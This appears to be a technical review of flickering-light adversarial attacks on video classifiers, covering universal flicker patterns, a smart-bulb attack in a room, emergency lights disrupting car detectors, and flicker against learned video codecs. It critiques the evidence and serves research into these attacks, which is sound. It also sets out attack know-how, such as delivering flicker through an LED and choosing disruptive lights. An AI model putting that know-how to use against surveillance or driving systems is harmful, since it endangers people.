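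Both patterns fool I3D, so rapid flicker isn't necessary to fool it. With $\beta_1$ at zero, the loss doesn't penalise a constant tint, so part of the 7.45% may be a steady colour cast. These results fit the evidence that video classifiers rely heavily on how single frames look.

Pony and colleagues say that the smooth pattern is less noticeable, even though it has greater thickness. If they are right, thickness is a poor guide to visibility, and a table that ranks attacks by perturbation size may put them in the wrong order.

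### Do people notice?

The published paper makes weaker claims about how hard the flicker is to notice than an earlier version, *Flickering Adversarial Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Naeh, Pony and Mannor, 2020). The earlier version calls the perturbation "practically unnoticeable by human observers", while the published abstract says that it "in some cases may be unnoticeable". The earlier version also says that viewers could easily mistake the flicker for changing light, "if visible by the human eye at all". The published version drops the quoted phrase.

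Pony and colleagues ran no test with viewers to support either wording, but they link to their attacked videos so that readers can look for themselves. The stronger claim still appears in later work. *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification* (2022) cites Pony and colleagues and describes the flicker as imperceptible to human observers, and Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the offset is "practically unnoticed".

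*Just One Moment*, published by another team the same year (2021), disagrees that a flicker attack is inconspicuous enough. It cites earlier work to argue that people detect artifacts that change over time more easily than spatial ones.

Research on human vision gives this objection some support. A flicker can be too fast to see, but a video at 25 frames per second can't hold more than 12.5 swings per second. In the experiment reported in *No attentional capture from invisible flicker*, viewers detected a flickering disc about 96% of the time at 20 to 48 swings per second, and did no better than chance at 60 or more. A flicker pattern in an ordinary video is far slower than that, so it can go unnoticed only if it is faint.

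The flicker also has to be faint at speeds where the eye is most sensitive to it. In *elaTCSF*, Cai, Bozorgian and colleagues (2025) measured how well 16 people could detect slight changes in a television's brightness, and sensitivity peaked at around 8 swings per second. *Perceptual Visibility Model for Temporal Contrast Changes in Periphery* (2022) puts the peak near 10. The thin juggling pattern swings 7.6 times per second, which is close to the worst possible speed for an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

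Cai and colleagues also found that larger flickering areas were easier to detect, which is a disadvantage for an attack that tints the whole picture. The evidence is mixed for slow flicker, since the 2022 paper also describes measurements in which sensitivity to it fell as the area grew.

These measurements allow a rough check on whether the smoother pattern is harder to see. Cai and colleagues reproduce a formula from an industry standard for displays that gives the eye's sensitivity at each speed, where sensitivity is 1 divided by the smallest detectable contrast. Sensitivity is about 171 at 7.6 swings per second and 44 at 1.2. The eye is thus almost four times less sensitive to the smooth juggling pattern, which is only 2.5 times as thick as the thin one. Multiplying thickness by sensitivity makes the smooth pattern about 35% less visible, and the same calculation for the easier clip gives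 about 40%. So Pony and colleagues are probably right that the smoother pattern is harder to see, and right to penalise change over time as well as thickness.

A viewer should easily see the average I3D pattern on a plain grey picture if its three colours rise and fall together. The pattern has a thickness of 1.0% and an equivalent speed of 3.4 swings per second. At that speed, the formula puts the detection threshold at a contrast of just under 1%. A 1% shift in the pixel values of a mid-grey area changes its brightness on an ordinary screen by about 4%, because brightness rises faster than pixel value.

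This estimate could overstate how visible the flicker is. The formula covers only brightness, and a pattern that raises red while lowering green changes brightness less. Movement in the scene may also hide changes that would stand out on a blank screen. "In some cases" seems fair, but nobody has supplied the evidence needed to support "practically unnoticeable".

Cai and colleagues showed people two intervals in random order, one with flicker and one without, and looked for the contrast at which viewers correctly picked the one with flicker 75% of the time. A similar experiment with clean and attacked clips would not be hard to run.

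A viewer might also notice the flicker without finding it suspicious, which would be good enough for many attackers. *StyleFool* (2022), which is about a different attack on video classifiers, describes a study that comes closer to testing this. One group of 80 people judged how natural 20 videos looked, half of them attacked. Another 80 saw clean and attacked versions side by side and had to say which were real. They could also answer "both real", "both unreal" or "unable to judge". The first task is more realistic for a flicker attack, because someone watching a tampered video won't normally have the original to compare it with.

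## One flicker pattern for every video

A pattern computed for one video is of little use against a live camera, so Pony and colleagues also looked for patterns that they could compute in advance from some videos and add to others. Some of these patterns target a single action, and the universal ones target all 400 actions in Kinetics. The results date from 2021, and the researchers attacked networks from 2017.

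### Averaging over many clips

The objective barely changes. The flicker loss becomes an average over $N$ clips, and the penalties on size and change stay as they were:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} L(X_n + \delta) + \lambda\,(\beta_1 D_1 + \beta_2 D_2)$$

Here $X_n$ is the $n$th clip and $\delta$ is the one pattern that every clip receives. At each iteration, the optimiser takes the next batch of eight clips, adds $\delta$ to each, averages the losses and adjusts $\delta$ once.

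The flicker loss has zero gradient for each clip that the pattern already fools by the full margin, so the remaining clips determine how the pattern changes. But its gradients are also weak when the model is confident, so optimisation may make little progress on the videos that the model recognises most confidently.

A tint that hurts one video may help the model on another, so a universal pattern can use only those colour changes that do more harm than good overall. It has to be far thicker than a pattern made for one video:

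| Made for | Model | Fooling ratio | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One video | I3D | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
| One action | I3D | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| All actions | I3D | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| All actions | R3D | 90.3% | 17.8% | 25.5% |
| All actions | R(2+1)D | 79.0% | 18.1% | 21.0% |
| All actions | MC3 | 77.1% | 18.3% | 24.5% |
| All actions, any starting frame | I3D | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

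A thickness of 15.5% means that the average offset is about 40 steps out of 255. An offset that large is visible, and Pony and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They suggest using such patterns against systems that no human watches, or where viewers would notice the flicker but not suspect an attack.

The penalties have the same weights as before but a much larger effect. The universal I3D pattern is 15.5 times as thick as the average single-video pattern, so its squared size is about 240 times as large. If the penalty on one video was roughly a thousandth, it is now a few tenths, which is comparable to the loss itself. The optimiser may therefore settle on a pattern that fails on the hardest videos, because the tint needed to flip their labels would add more to the penalty than it took off the loss.

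### One action or all of them

For the class-wide patterns, Pony and colleagues picked 100 of the 400 actions at random. For each action, they made a pattern from its training videos and tested it on its validation videos. The average fooling ratio was 90.2%, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points between actions. Since no ratio can exceed 100%, some actions must have had ratios below 80%, but Pony and colleagues don't say which.

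They made the universal patterns from the whole validation set, about 20,000 videos, and tested the I3D pattern on 5,000 videos from the test set. That is enough to estimate the 93.0% to within about a percentage point. But they report only one optimised pattern per model, so we can't tell how much luck in the optimisation contributed.

The pattern made for all actions does three points better than the patterns made for single actions, which seems odd. The universal pattern is thicker, and Pony and colleagues made it from 20,000 videos, whereas a single Kinetics action has only about 550 training videos. Either difference could explain the gap.

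A class-wide pattern would ideally affect only its own class. An attacker who wants a surveillance system to miss shoplifting doesn't want it to mislabel every other customer, because that would draw attention. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, Li, Song and colleagues (2018) added a second term to their loss that rewards correct labels on all other actions. Their patterns had spatial detail and targeted "applying lipstick" in UCF-101. Without the extra term, the model mislabelled 84% of the lipstick clips but labelled only 45% of the other clips correctly. Adding the term raised accuracy on the other clips to 88%, while the share of lipstick clips mislabelled stayed close to 84%. Pony and colleagues' objective has no such term, so their class-wide patterns probably disrupt other actions as well.

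### When the attacker doesn't know where a clip begins

So far, the pattern has always started on the first frame of the clip. An attacker can't count on that with a live feed. The classifier processes a window of recent frames that moves forward as new frames arrive, so the pattern may be at any point in its cycle when a window begins.

Misalignment can make a pattern much less effective. In 2018, Li and colleagues tested their patterns on C3D, a network that takes 16 frames at a time. The lipstick pattern fooled it on 84% of clips when aligned, but on an average of 68% across all 16 possible alignments. For "sliding hand right", a hand gesture from Jester, the average was 52%.

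Their remedy was to treat the pattern as a loop and shift it during training, and Pony and colleagues do the same with flicker. Shifting a four-frame pattern by one frame turns 1, 2, 3, 4 into 2, 3, 4, 1. At each iteration, every clip gets its own random shift $\tau$, from 1 to the length of the clip. Because the alignment changes unpredictably, the optimiser has to find offsets that work for most alignments. Pony and colleagues also apply random shifts in the test.

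The resulting time-invariant pattern fools I3D on 83.1% of clips, ten percentage points less than the aligned one. It is also thicker, at 18.0% against 15.5%, so the difference in fooling ratio understates the disadvantage of time invariance.

The ten-point drop is relative to an attacker who is perfectly in step, which a real attacker won't be. Pony and colleagues don't report how often the ordinary universal pattern works when it is out of step, which would be a more useful comparison. Li and colleagues did make this comparison in 2018, and random shifts raised the average success rate over alignments from 68 to 84% for lipstick and from 52 to 85% for the gesture. The gain for flicker could be smaller or larger.

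A simple model shows what it takes for a flickering pattern to work at every alignment. Suppose that the classifier's score responded to each offset separately and in proportion, with weight $w_t$ for frame $t$. For one colour channel, the effect of a pattern shifted by $\tau$ would be $\sum_t w_t\,\delta_{t+\tau}$. Averaging over all $T$ shifts gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau}\sum_t w_t\,\delta_{t+\tau} = \bar{\delta}\sum_t w_t$$

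where $\bar{\delta}$ is the average offset. The flicker has cancelled out, and only the steady part of the tint is left. A constant tint would have the same average effect without costing anything in $D_2$, the penalty on change.

Yet the optimised pattern has a roughness of 14.0%. A constant tint was possible and had an advantage, so the changes between frames probably help the attack. This fits how I3D works. It slides the same filters along the whole clip, so a filter that reacts to a jump from red to green will react whenever the jump occurs. It also sets negative responses to zero, so the reactions to opposite jumps needn't cancel. The argument isn't conclusive, because the optimiser may have got stuck or produced a pattern that works at most alignments but fails at the rest.

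### What random flicker achieves

The experiment with the 93% fooling ratio let each offset reach 20% of the pixel range in either direction, so the whole picture could jump by 40% of the range from one frame to the next. Perhaps any flicker that strong would confuse the model.

Pony and colleagues compared each optimised pattern with three kinds of random flicker. The first draws each offset uniformly between the optimised pattern's lowest and highest values. The second randomly sets each offset to one of those two extremes. The third is the optimised pattern with its offsets randomly shuffled. The table gives the fooling ratios on I3D.

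| Limit | Uniform | Two extremes | Shuffled copy | Optimised | Lead over shuffled copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.4% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 26.2% | 14.3 points |
| 10% | 14.2% | 23.6% | 22.9% | 58.4% | 35.5 points |
| 15% | 20.3% | 34.2% | 29.3% | 78.1% | 48.8 points |
| 20% | 32.1% | 48.0% | 42.0% | 93.0% | 51.0 points |

At the 20% limit, an unoptimised pattern fools I3D on nearly half of the clips. So about half of the headline figure reflects I3D's weakness to strong flicker of any kind.

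Images are very different from video in this respect. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea of using one perturbation for all inputs. Its perturbation fooled an image classifier on 85% of images, while random noise of the same overall size fooled it on only 10%.

Size may explain most of the contrast. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure a perturbation by squaring the change to every colour value, adding the squares and taking the square root. Their universal perturbation had a size of 2,000 by this measure, and they estimate that random noise would need a size of about 20,000 to fool a classifier on a typical image. A pattern that alternates between plus and minus 20% has a size of almost exactly 20,000 per frame at I3D's resolution. The networks differ, so the match is partly luck, but random flicker at this limit is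 clearly in the size range where random changes cause errors.

The shuffled copy is the fairest of the three baselines because it has exactly the same thickness as the optimised pattern, 15.5%. If the two extremes are plus and minus 20%, the baseline that picks between them has a thickness of 20%, which may be why it beats the shuffled copy by six points. The uniform pattern would have an average thickness of only about 10%.

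Comparing models by their raw fooling ratios is also misleading. R3D looks almost as vulnerable as I3D, at 90.3%, but a shuffled copy of the pattern already reaches 57.6%, so optimisation adds only 33 points. R(2+1)D looks much sturdier at 79.0%, but optimisation adds 40 points there.

### Does the order of the colours matter?

The shuffled copy keeps every offset but loses more than half of the fooling ratio, so the optimised pattern's advantage must come from where the offsets are. The shuffle moves offsets between colour channels as well as between frames, so the experiment doesn't quite show that I3D is sensitive to the order of colours in time. A frame with more red and less green may end up with more of both. If the original pattern made the whole clip slightly redder on average, the shuffle would also remove most of that cast.

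Two further tests, which Pony and colleagues don't report, would separate these effects. One would shuffle whole frames, keeping each frame's red, green and blue offsets together, so that only the order in time changes. The other would apply a constant tint at the same limit, since all three random baselines flicker.

Judging by their roughness figures, however, rapid alternation seems to help the attack on at least two networks, R3D and MC3. If offsets between plus and minus 20% came in random order, the expected average change from one frame to the next would be at most about 20%. The optimised patterns have a roughness of 25.5% for R3D and 24.5% for MC3, so they switch between high and low more often than chance would produce, even though the optimisation penalised this.

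Later work on patterns with spatial detail gives this some support. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* describes a universal pattern that makes neighbouring frames look as different as possible to an image network. A loop of just two frames worked about as well as one of 32, and shifting the longer loop by up to eight frames made little difference.

A pattern doesn't always have to change over time. In 2018, Li and colleagues tested a single still pattern repeated on every frame. It fooled the model as often as their moving pattern on "sliding hand right" (85% each), but less often on "shaking hand" (71% of clips against 79%). They attribute the difference to motion, because no other gesture in Jester moves like a handshake. Whether a still pattern is enough remains an open question in 2026. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (2026) uses one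 fixed pattern to mislead models that trace an object through a video, whereas *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection* (2026) found a single repeated frame too weak against networks that compress several frames together.

### Patterns made on another model

Pony and colleagues also tested how well universal patterns transfer between their three ResNets. The table shows how often R3D fails under random flicker, a pattern made on R(2+1)D, and a pattern made on R3D itself.

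| Limit | Two extremes | Shuffled copy | Made on R(2+1)D | Made on R3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 27.6% | 34.3% |
| 10% | 36.7% | 31.9% | 52.7% | 70.4% |
| 15% | 48.6% | 44.6% | 64.4% | 83.4% |
| 20% | 54.6% | 57.6% | 74.6% | 90.3% |

The 74.6% is the best transfer result in the experiment, 20 points above a random choice between the two extremes and 17 above the shuffled copy. Across all six pairings of the ResNets at the 20% limit, transferred patterns fool the target on 56 to 75% of clips, 12 to 17 points more than the better random baseline. An attacker with full access to the target gains 30 to 37 points over the same baseline, so transferred patterns keep between a third and a half of the benefit of optimisation.

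Pony and colleagues note in their supplement that patterns made on the target model always do best, followed by transferred patterns and then random ones. That is true of the averages, but transferred patterns sometimes beat random ones only slightly. At the 5% limit, a pattern made on R(2+1)D fools MC3 on 18.4% of clips, and a random choice between the extremes fools it on 17.4%.

The fooling ratios of random patterns also vary a lot. On R3D at the 20% limit, the standard deviation for the two-extremes pattern is 11 points. If the ratios follow a bell curve, the best of 20 such patterns should reach about 75%, matching the best transferred pattern. An attacker who can try patterns on the target and see the labels might do just as well without a second model. This would work less well on I3D, where the standard deviation is 4.5 points and the best of 20 would reach only about 56%.

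The three ResNets have the same depth, training videos and input format, which should make transfer between them easier. *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* (2021) argues that video attacks often transfer poorly because different architectures respond to different patterns over time. It therefore optimises the attack over copies of the clip shifted in time, much as time-invariant flicker is trained. Time-invariant flicker might thus transfer better than ordinary flicker, but Pony and colleagues don't report a test. When *Breaking Temporal Consistency* adapted the method to universal patterns, the average fooling ratio rose from 61 to 71% for patterns made on one network but fell from 60 to 48% for patterns made on another.

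I3D would have been a harder and more interesting target, but Pony and colleagues left it out of the transfer experiment because its input is incompatible with the ResNets' input. The difference in picture size shouldn't matter, since a flicker pattern has the same three offsets per frame at any resolution. The difference in length is an obstacle for an aligned pattern, but an attacker could repeat a 16-frame loop to fill 90 frames, or cut 16 frames from a longer pattern.

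Chang, Sheybani and colleagues (2023), in *NetFlick*, also made a universal flicker pattern, ten frames long, to disrupt video compression as well as classification. Their results show that flicker can transfer to and from I3D. A pattern made on the SlowFast network fooled I3D on 85.1% of Jester clips, and one made on I3D fooled a third network, TPN, on 86.1%. It is harder to tell how much of this is due to optimisation, because the paper has no random baseline for classification, and I3D already mislabelled about 9% of the clips without any attack.

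## A smart bulb that misleads a camera in a room

A universal flicker pattern that works from any starting frame can be used in a physical scene, without editing the video file. Pony and colleagues played their patterns through a coloured LED bulb in a room while a camera filmed a person there, and I3D mislabelled what the person was doing.

Pony and colleagues chose flicker partly because a single lamp can produce it in a physical scene. A flicker pattern puts no shapes into a frame, so an attacker doesn't have to print anything or touch any object, and the result can pass for an ordinary change in lighting. Some earlier video attacks tried to alter as few frames as possible, but Pony and colleagues wanted to spread the change over the whole clip. They argue that isolated changes look unnatural to viewers and are easier for image-based detectors to catch.

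### Turning offsets into lamplight

A flicker pattern has both positive and negative offsets, but a lamp can't emit negative light. Pony and colleagues therefore set the bulb's normal brightness to about half its maximum, so that a positive offset brightens the bulb and a negative one dims it.

The bulb's colours also differ from the camera's. Red light from the bulb registers mostly in the camera's red channel but also partly in green and blue, and the camera isn't equally sensitive to all three colours. Pony and colleagues measured these differences and corrected the bulb's output for them.

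Nothing synchronises the bulb with the camera, so the attack uses time-invariant patterns. These work from any starting frame, but only if the bulb's colour changes match the camera's frame rate. The random shifts in training also cover only whole frames, whereas a real bulb may change colour in the middle of an exposure.

Smoother patterns suffer less from such half-frame errors. Suppose the shutter stays open for the whole frame and the lamp always changes halfway through. Each frame then records the average of two neighbouring offsets. If an offset swings as a smooth wave $f$ times per second, averaging shrinks the swing to $\cos(\pi f/25)$ of its size. The thin "juggling balls" pattern from the single-video experiment, at 7.6 swings per second, would lose 42% of its swing, while the smooth one, at 1.2, would lose about 1%. Pony and colleagues had another reason to make the patterns smoother: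 the bulb takes time to brighten and dim.

### "Ironing" becomes "drawing"

The camera streamed 25 frames per second to a computer, where I3D made two predictions per second, the most the hardware allowed. Pony and colleagues tried two versions of the attack.

In the first, the attacker knows the scene and the action. Pony and colleagues filmed someone ironing under normal light, computed a time-invariant pattern for that recording, and played it through the bulb during a new performance, in which the person wore different clothes and stood in a different position. I3D labelled the action "drawing". In their supplement, Pony and colleagues describe the attack as very effective "even with a small perturbation".

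They also plot the probabilities over time. "Ironing" is the top label before the bulb starts to flicker, "drawing" overtakes it during the attack, and "ironing" recovers afterwards. Both changes are delayed because I3D's 90-frame window takes 3.6 seconds to fill. One second after the flicker starts, only 25 of the 90 frames contain it. The label may still flip before the window is full if part of the pattern is enough to change it. When the flicker stops, the old frames also take 3.6 seconds to leave the window, so the wrong label can outlast the attack.

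Because of this delay, an attacker who wants to disguise a two-second action has to start the flicker beforehand, and the window will still contain some frames from before the action. The attack may also be weaker when the flicker fills only part of the window, since training with shifted loops prepares the pattern only for full windows.

The second version uses a universal pattern and needs no knowledge of the scene or the action. Pony and colleagues say people can see this pattern because it has to be universal and time-invariant.

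### No success rate for the bulb

The evidence for both versions consists of videos and the one plot of probabilities, which show that the attack can work in a real room. Pony and colleagues don't report how many scenes they tried, how often the label changed, or how the result depended on the distance between the lamp and the person, so we can't tell how often the attack would work.

Nguyen and colleagues write in a figure caption of their 2023 survey that the flickering bulb misleads I3D, R3D and MC3 "at a 93% fooling ratio". But that is I3D's digital result for a pattern aligned with the start of the clip, and the bulb experiment didn't include R3D or MC3. The closest thing to an estimate for the universal bulb attack is the 83.1% that the time-invariant pattern reached in video files, which is probably too high.

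Surveys also disagree about whether people would notice the attack. Nguyen and colleagues call the offset practically unnoticed, but *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (2023) lists the LED attack as not imperceptible. The second description is correct for the universal version. For the scene-based version, the only evidence is the remark about a small perturbation.

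A more serious gap is that the experiment had no control with random flicker. In the digital tests, random offsets of plus or minus 20% fooled I3D on 48% of clips. A bulb that flickered strongly at random might therefore have changed some labels too, so we can't tell from the videos how much the optimisation added. Pony and colleagues also don't give the margin $m$ used in the flicker loss for these patterns, which matters because filming through a camera can easily undo a small margin.

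When Nguyen and colleagues wrote their survey, they knew of no other physical attack on action recognition. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) reports success rates for an attack with printed textures on V-JEPA2-L, a newer video model. After printing and refilming, the textures succeeded in 28.2% of cases for action recognition and 32.1% for action anticipation. An older method's rates were 5.1 and 3.5 percentage points lower. These rates don't predict how a lamp would do, because the camera and the printed object could move freely and a printed texture has fine detail that can be lost. But they are far below the rates common in digital experiments, which is a good reason not to substitute a digital figure for the one missing from the bulb experiment.

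Lighting tests on other new models have also been mostly digital. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) criticizes the reliance on digital tests for models that combine images and text, and uses real lamps instead. But its light falls on part of the scene and doesn't flicker.

### Why lamplight isn't a uniform offset

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023), another survey, models the bulb as global ambient light with one red, green and blue value per frame. Pony and colleagues compute the flicker pattern this way. Real light behaves differently because a camera records the light that surfaces reflect.

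Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, give a more realistic formula for a related attack. For a lamp that changes slowly, it reduces to

$$I = R\,(A + Bf)$$

where $I$ is the light that a pixel records, $R$ is how strongly the surface reflects, $A$ is the other light in the room, $B$ is the lamp's light at full power, and $f$ is the lamp's level between 0 and 1. Each colour channel has its own values. If the lamp's level changes by $\Delta f$, the recorded light changes by $RB\,\Delta f$, which is large for a white wall and almost nothing for a black jacket.

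A pixel value in a video file is roughly proportional to the recorded light raised to the power 1/2.2, not to the light itself. Sayles and colleagues also use this approximation. The table applies it to a lamp that is the only light in the room and becomes 20% brighter. The last column shows a digital offset that has the same effect on the wall.

| Surface | Pixel value before | Lamp 20% brighter | Digital offset of 17 |
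|---|---|---|---|
| White wall | 200 | 217 | 217 |
| Grey shirt | 100 | 109 | 117 |
| Dark trousers | 20 | 22 | 37 |

The digital offset lightens the trousers much more than the lamp does. It also washes out the picture by reducing the relative contrast between dark and light surfaces, which a brighter lamp doesn't change. Extra red light shows up on a white shirt but hardly at all on a deep blue one, whereas a digital red offset affects both equally.

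A small lamp's light spreads out as it travels, so a surface three metres away gets about a ninth of the light it would get at one metre. A person near the lamp may therefore flicker strongly in front of a wall that hardly changes. Where something blocks the lamp, surfaces get only light reflected off other things, and these shadows shift as the person moves. The real pattern thus has some spatial structure, which depends on the scene.

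The same formula limits how strong the flicker can be. Take a mid-grey surface with a pixel value of 128 under the half-lit bulb. Turning the bulb up to full power doubles the light and raises the pixel to about 175, an increase of 19% of the full range. The universal time-invariant pattern has an *average* offset of 18%, so on this surface the bulb could barely exceed that average to produce the larger positive offsets. If daylight contributes as much light as the half-lit bulb, full power raises the pixel by only 10% of the range. In the digital tests, lowering the limit from 20% to 10% cut the universal pattern's fooling ratio on I3D from 93.0% to 58.4%. A sunlit room could therefore be a serious obstacle, although Pony and colleagues don't report testing one.

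Sayles and colleagues avoid much of this problem by photographing the scene twice, once with the lamp at full power and once without it. The difference between the two photographs shows how each pixel responds to the lamp, including the effects of distance, colour and shadow. This works well for a mug on a table but is harder to apply to a person ironing, who won't be in exactly the same position in both photographs.

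### What the camera does to the flicker

Many cameras adjust their exposure automatically. When the lamp dims, the camera lets in more light or amplifies the signal, which partly undoes the attacker's change. Automatic white balance can also remove a colour cast. Both corrections take time, so they should weaken slow changes more than fast ones. A slow bulb and a long exposure weaken fast changes, so the attacker may be left with only a middle range of speeds. Pony and colleagues don't say whether they fixed the camera's exposure.

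Some cameras process light in ways that no offset can describe. To capture both bright and dark areas, they merge several exposures of different lengths into one frame, which relies on the light staying constant. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) pointed a pulsed light at eight cameras. The pulses reached some exposures more than others, and on some cameras the added light made the merged picture darker. An iPhone 16 Pro produced extremely dark frames 50.0% of the time, and a battery-powered Wyze security camera did so 33.7% of the time.

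Domeke and colleagues compared their pulsed light with steady light and with light flashing at random frequencies, a kind of control that the bulb experiment lacks. The pulsed light triggered the Wyze camera's low-visibility response in all ten trials, and the other two never did. The timing of the pulses therefore mattered, and extra light alone couldn't explain the result. Unlike a flicker attack, theirs doesn't target a recognition model, and it works best in the dark, at short range and with the light aimed almost straight at the camera. Still, it shows that a lamp's effect on the final picture can differ from the expected effect in direction as well as size.

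### When fast flicker becomes stripes

A lamp can also flicker too fast for a person to see and still leave a visible pattern in a single image. Most inexpensive cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of a picture one after another. If the lamp changes colour meanwhile, the rows record different colours and the picture contains horizontal stripes. Sayles and colleagues optimised such stripes so that an image classifier labelled a coffee mug as "perfume". In physical tests from various angles, they got this label in 84% of photographs taken with an exposure of 1/2000 of a second. The attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second, because each row then averages over many changes of the lamp. Bright surroundings also weakened the attack.

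These stripes vary within a frame, which makes them nearly the reverse of a flicker pattern. Sayles and colleagues also used cross-entropy on the target label instead of the flicker loss. But the two effects can overlap. If a smart bulb changes colour while a rolling shutter is partway down the frame, the top of the picture has the old tint and the bottom has the new one.

Stripes on video need more careful timing, or they drift up or down the picture and the label keeps changing. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tracked an approaching car and adjusted an LED that lit a traffic sign. In an outdoor test, the car's camera system misread the sign in up to 94% of frames. To control which wrong label the system gave, they also needed a sensor clamped to the camera's power wire. With the sensor, their success rate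 was up to 97%.

### Emergency lights and driver assistance

Flashing light can disrupt computer vision even when nobody has optimised it to do so. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated whether emergency lights interfere with software that detects cars. They started from 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They filmed cars with flashing lights on the roof, using a smartphone and cameras from seven driver-assistance systems, including a Tesla Model 3's. They ran four widely used object detectors on the footage.

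With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the Tesla footage contained a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it rose and fell repeatedly, and for three detectors it dropped below 0.4. In the most extreme pair of frames, one detector's confidence was 0.98 without the lights and 0.03 with them. A system that ignores low-confidence detections would miss the car in such a frame.

Feldman and colleagues found that the confidence fluctuated about 1.3 times per second, and a light sensor pointed at the lamps recorded the same rhythm. They attribute the drops to lens flare, which is light scattered inside the camera, and which changes the car's colours in the picture. The effect was strongest in the dark. In one comparison, a detector's lowest confidence was 0.59 at night and 0.95 in bright daylight. A slower shutter also made the confidence less stable, but changing the frame rate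 made no difference.

It makes sense that the frame rate doesn't matter, because these detectors process each frame separately. The flashing makes the car hard to recognise in some frames, but it doesn't confuse the detectors about the order of events, as it might confuse I3D. Software that tracks objects from frame to frame could in principle fill these gaps, but three trackers that Feldman and colleagues tried didn't.

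Some lights disrupted detection much more than others. One detector found the car with a confidence of at least 0.9 in 90% of frames under a set of blue lights, but its confidence fell below 0.4 in 20% of frames under a red and blue set. Colour alone probably doesn't explain this, since detection was similarly unstable under blue, yellow and red lights in a separate test. An attacker could choose the most disruptive lights on sale without computing a pattern or knowing anything about the detector.

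Feldman and colleagues caution that they had no access to Tesla's detectors, so their results may not explain the crashes. Driver distraction was a primary cause, and they couldn't determine why the cars' radar hadn't prevented the collisions. When they reported their findings to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, it replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not "responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights.

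## Flickering light against video compression

A flickering lamp can increase the amount of data needed to store and send a video, whether or not anyone classifies it. In NetFlick, Chang and colleagues kept the flicker pattern and visibility penalties of Pony and colleagues but used the pattern to attack a learned video codec, a set of neural networks that compresses a video and reconstructs it. They wanted the codec to use more bits and produce a worse picture. Misleading a classifier that received the reconstructed video was an optional goal.

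### How a codec saves bits

Neighbouring frames are usually almost identical, so a codec can save bits by sending only what has changed. The codec that Chang and colleagues attacked comes from *DVC* (2018). One of its networks estimates how each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame. Another predicts the new frame by using this motion map to shift the previous frame's pixels. The encoder compresses the motion map and the residual (the difference between the prediction and the real frame), and the decoder adds the residual to the same prediction.

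The frames come in groups of ten. The codec compresses the first frame of each group on its own, like a photograph, and predicts the other nine. *RoVISQ* (Chang, Javaheripi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on attacking codecs with pixel-by-pixel noise, explains that grouping lets viewers join a live stream partway through. It also stops errors from spreading beyond the group.

Suppose a camera films a blank grey wall with a pixel value of 100. Without flicker, the prediction is perfect and the residual is zero. If a flicker pattern adds 10 to one frame and subtracts 10 from the next, the wall goes from 110 to 90 and the residual is −20 at every pixel. Moving pixels from the previous frame can't remove this residual, because none of them has the right colour. In *OpenDVC* (2020), an open-source version of the codec, the prediction network's inputs are the previous frame, a shifted copy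 of it and the motion map, none of which contains the new frame's colours.

Three numbers per frame would be enough to describe the colour shift, but DVC has no component for colour changes across a whole frame, so the shift goes into the residual with every other prediction error. Flicker probably also disrupts the motion estimate, since colour changes make it harder to match points between frames. The resulting errors can affect later frames too. Mentzer, Toderici and colleagues (2022) point out in *VCT* that when a codec builds each frame from the last reconstruction, visual errors carry forward and take extra bits to correct.

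A steady tint would do much less harm. The first frame of the group would contain it, and so would every later prediction.

### Paying the attacker for the tint itself

Engineers train a codec to minimise a weighted sum of the bits it uses and the error in the picture. The attacker maximises the same sum. Let $R_t$ be the bits spent on frame $t$, $E_t$ the average squared error of the decoded frame, and $q$ the codec's quality setting, which runs from 256 to 2,048 in the experiments. With $N$ groups of frames, the attacker minimises

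$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t (R_t + q\,E_t) + \beta\,C + \zeta\,(D_1 + D_2)$$

where $C$ is a classification loss, $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the penalties on the size and change of the tint, and $\beta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. A hard limit also applies to each offset, normally 20% of the colour range.

The picture error $E_t$ compares the decoded frame with the *clean* frame, before the attacker tinted it. So the tint itself counts as damage, even if the codec reproduces the tinted video perfectly. In that case $E_t$ is just the average squared offset in frame $t$. Summing over the ten frames of a group gives $10\,D_1$ on average, and the part of the objective that depends on the size of the tint becomes

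$$(\zeta - 10q)\,D_1$$

The size penalty therefore restrains the tint only if $\zeta$ is more than ten times $q$, which means at least 2,560 at the lowest quality setting. Chang and colleagues don't give their value of $\zeta$. If it was lower, the objective rewarded a stronger tint, and only the 20% limit restrained it.

Wasting bits adds much less to the attacker's score than squared error does. An offset of 20% has a squared error of 0.04, which adds about 10 to the score at the lowest setting and 82 at the highest. DVC used 0.27 bits per pixel on one set of standard test videos in *RoVISQ*. If $R_t$ is also in bits per pixel, doubling that rate adds only 0.27. The bit count may then matter mostly for choosing each offset's direction, since alternating offsets are harder to predict than steady ones. The penalty on change, however, favors steady offsets.

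### Offline and online versions

In the offline version, the attacker knows the codec's parameters and computes a separate pattern for each video. Chang and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that standards bodies publish their codecs.

Chang and colleagues also say that an offline attacker could deliver the pattern with a lamp. It is hard to see how, because computing the pattern requires the finished video, but the lamp has to flicker during recording. An attacker could rehearse the scene, as Pony and colleagues did for their first bulb attack, but Chang and colleagues don't describe doing this. The offline results are best read as applying to an attacker who edits the video file.

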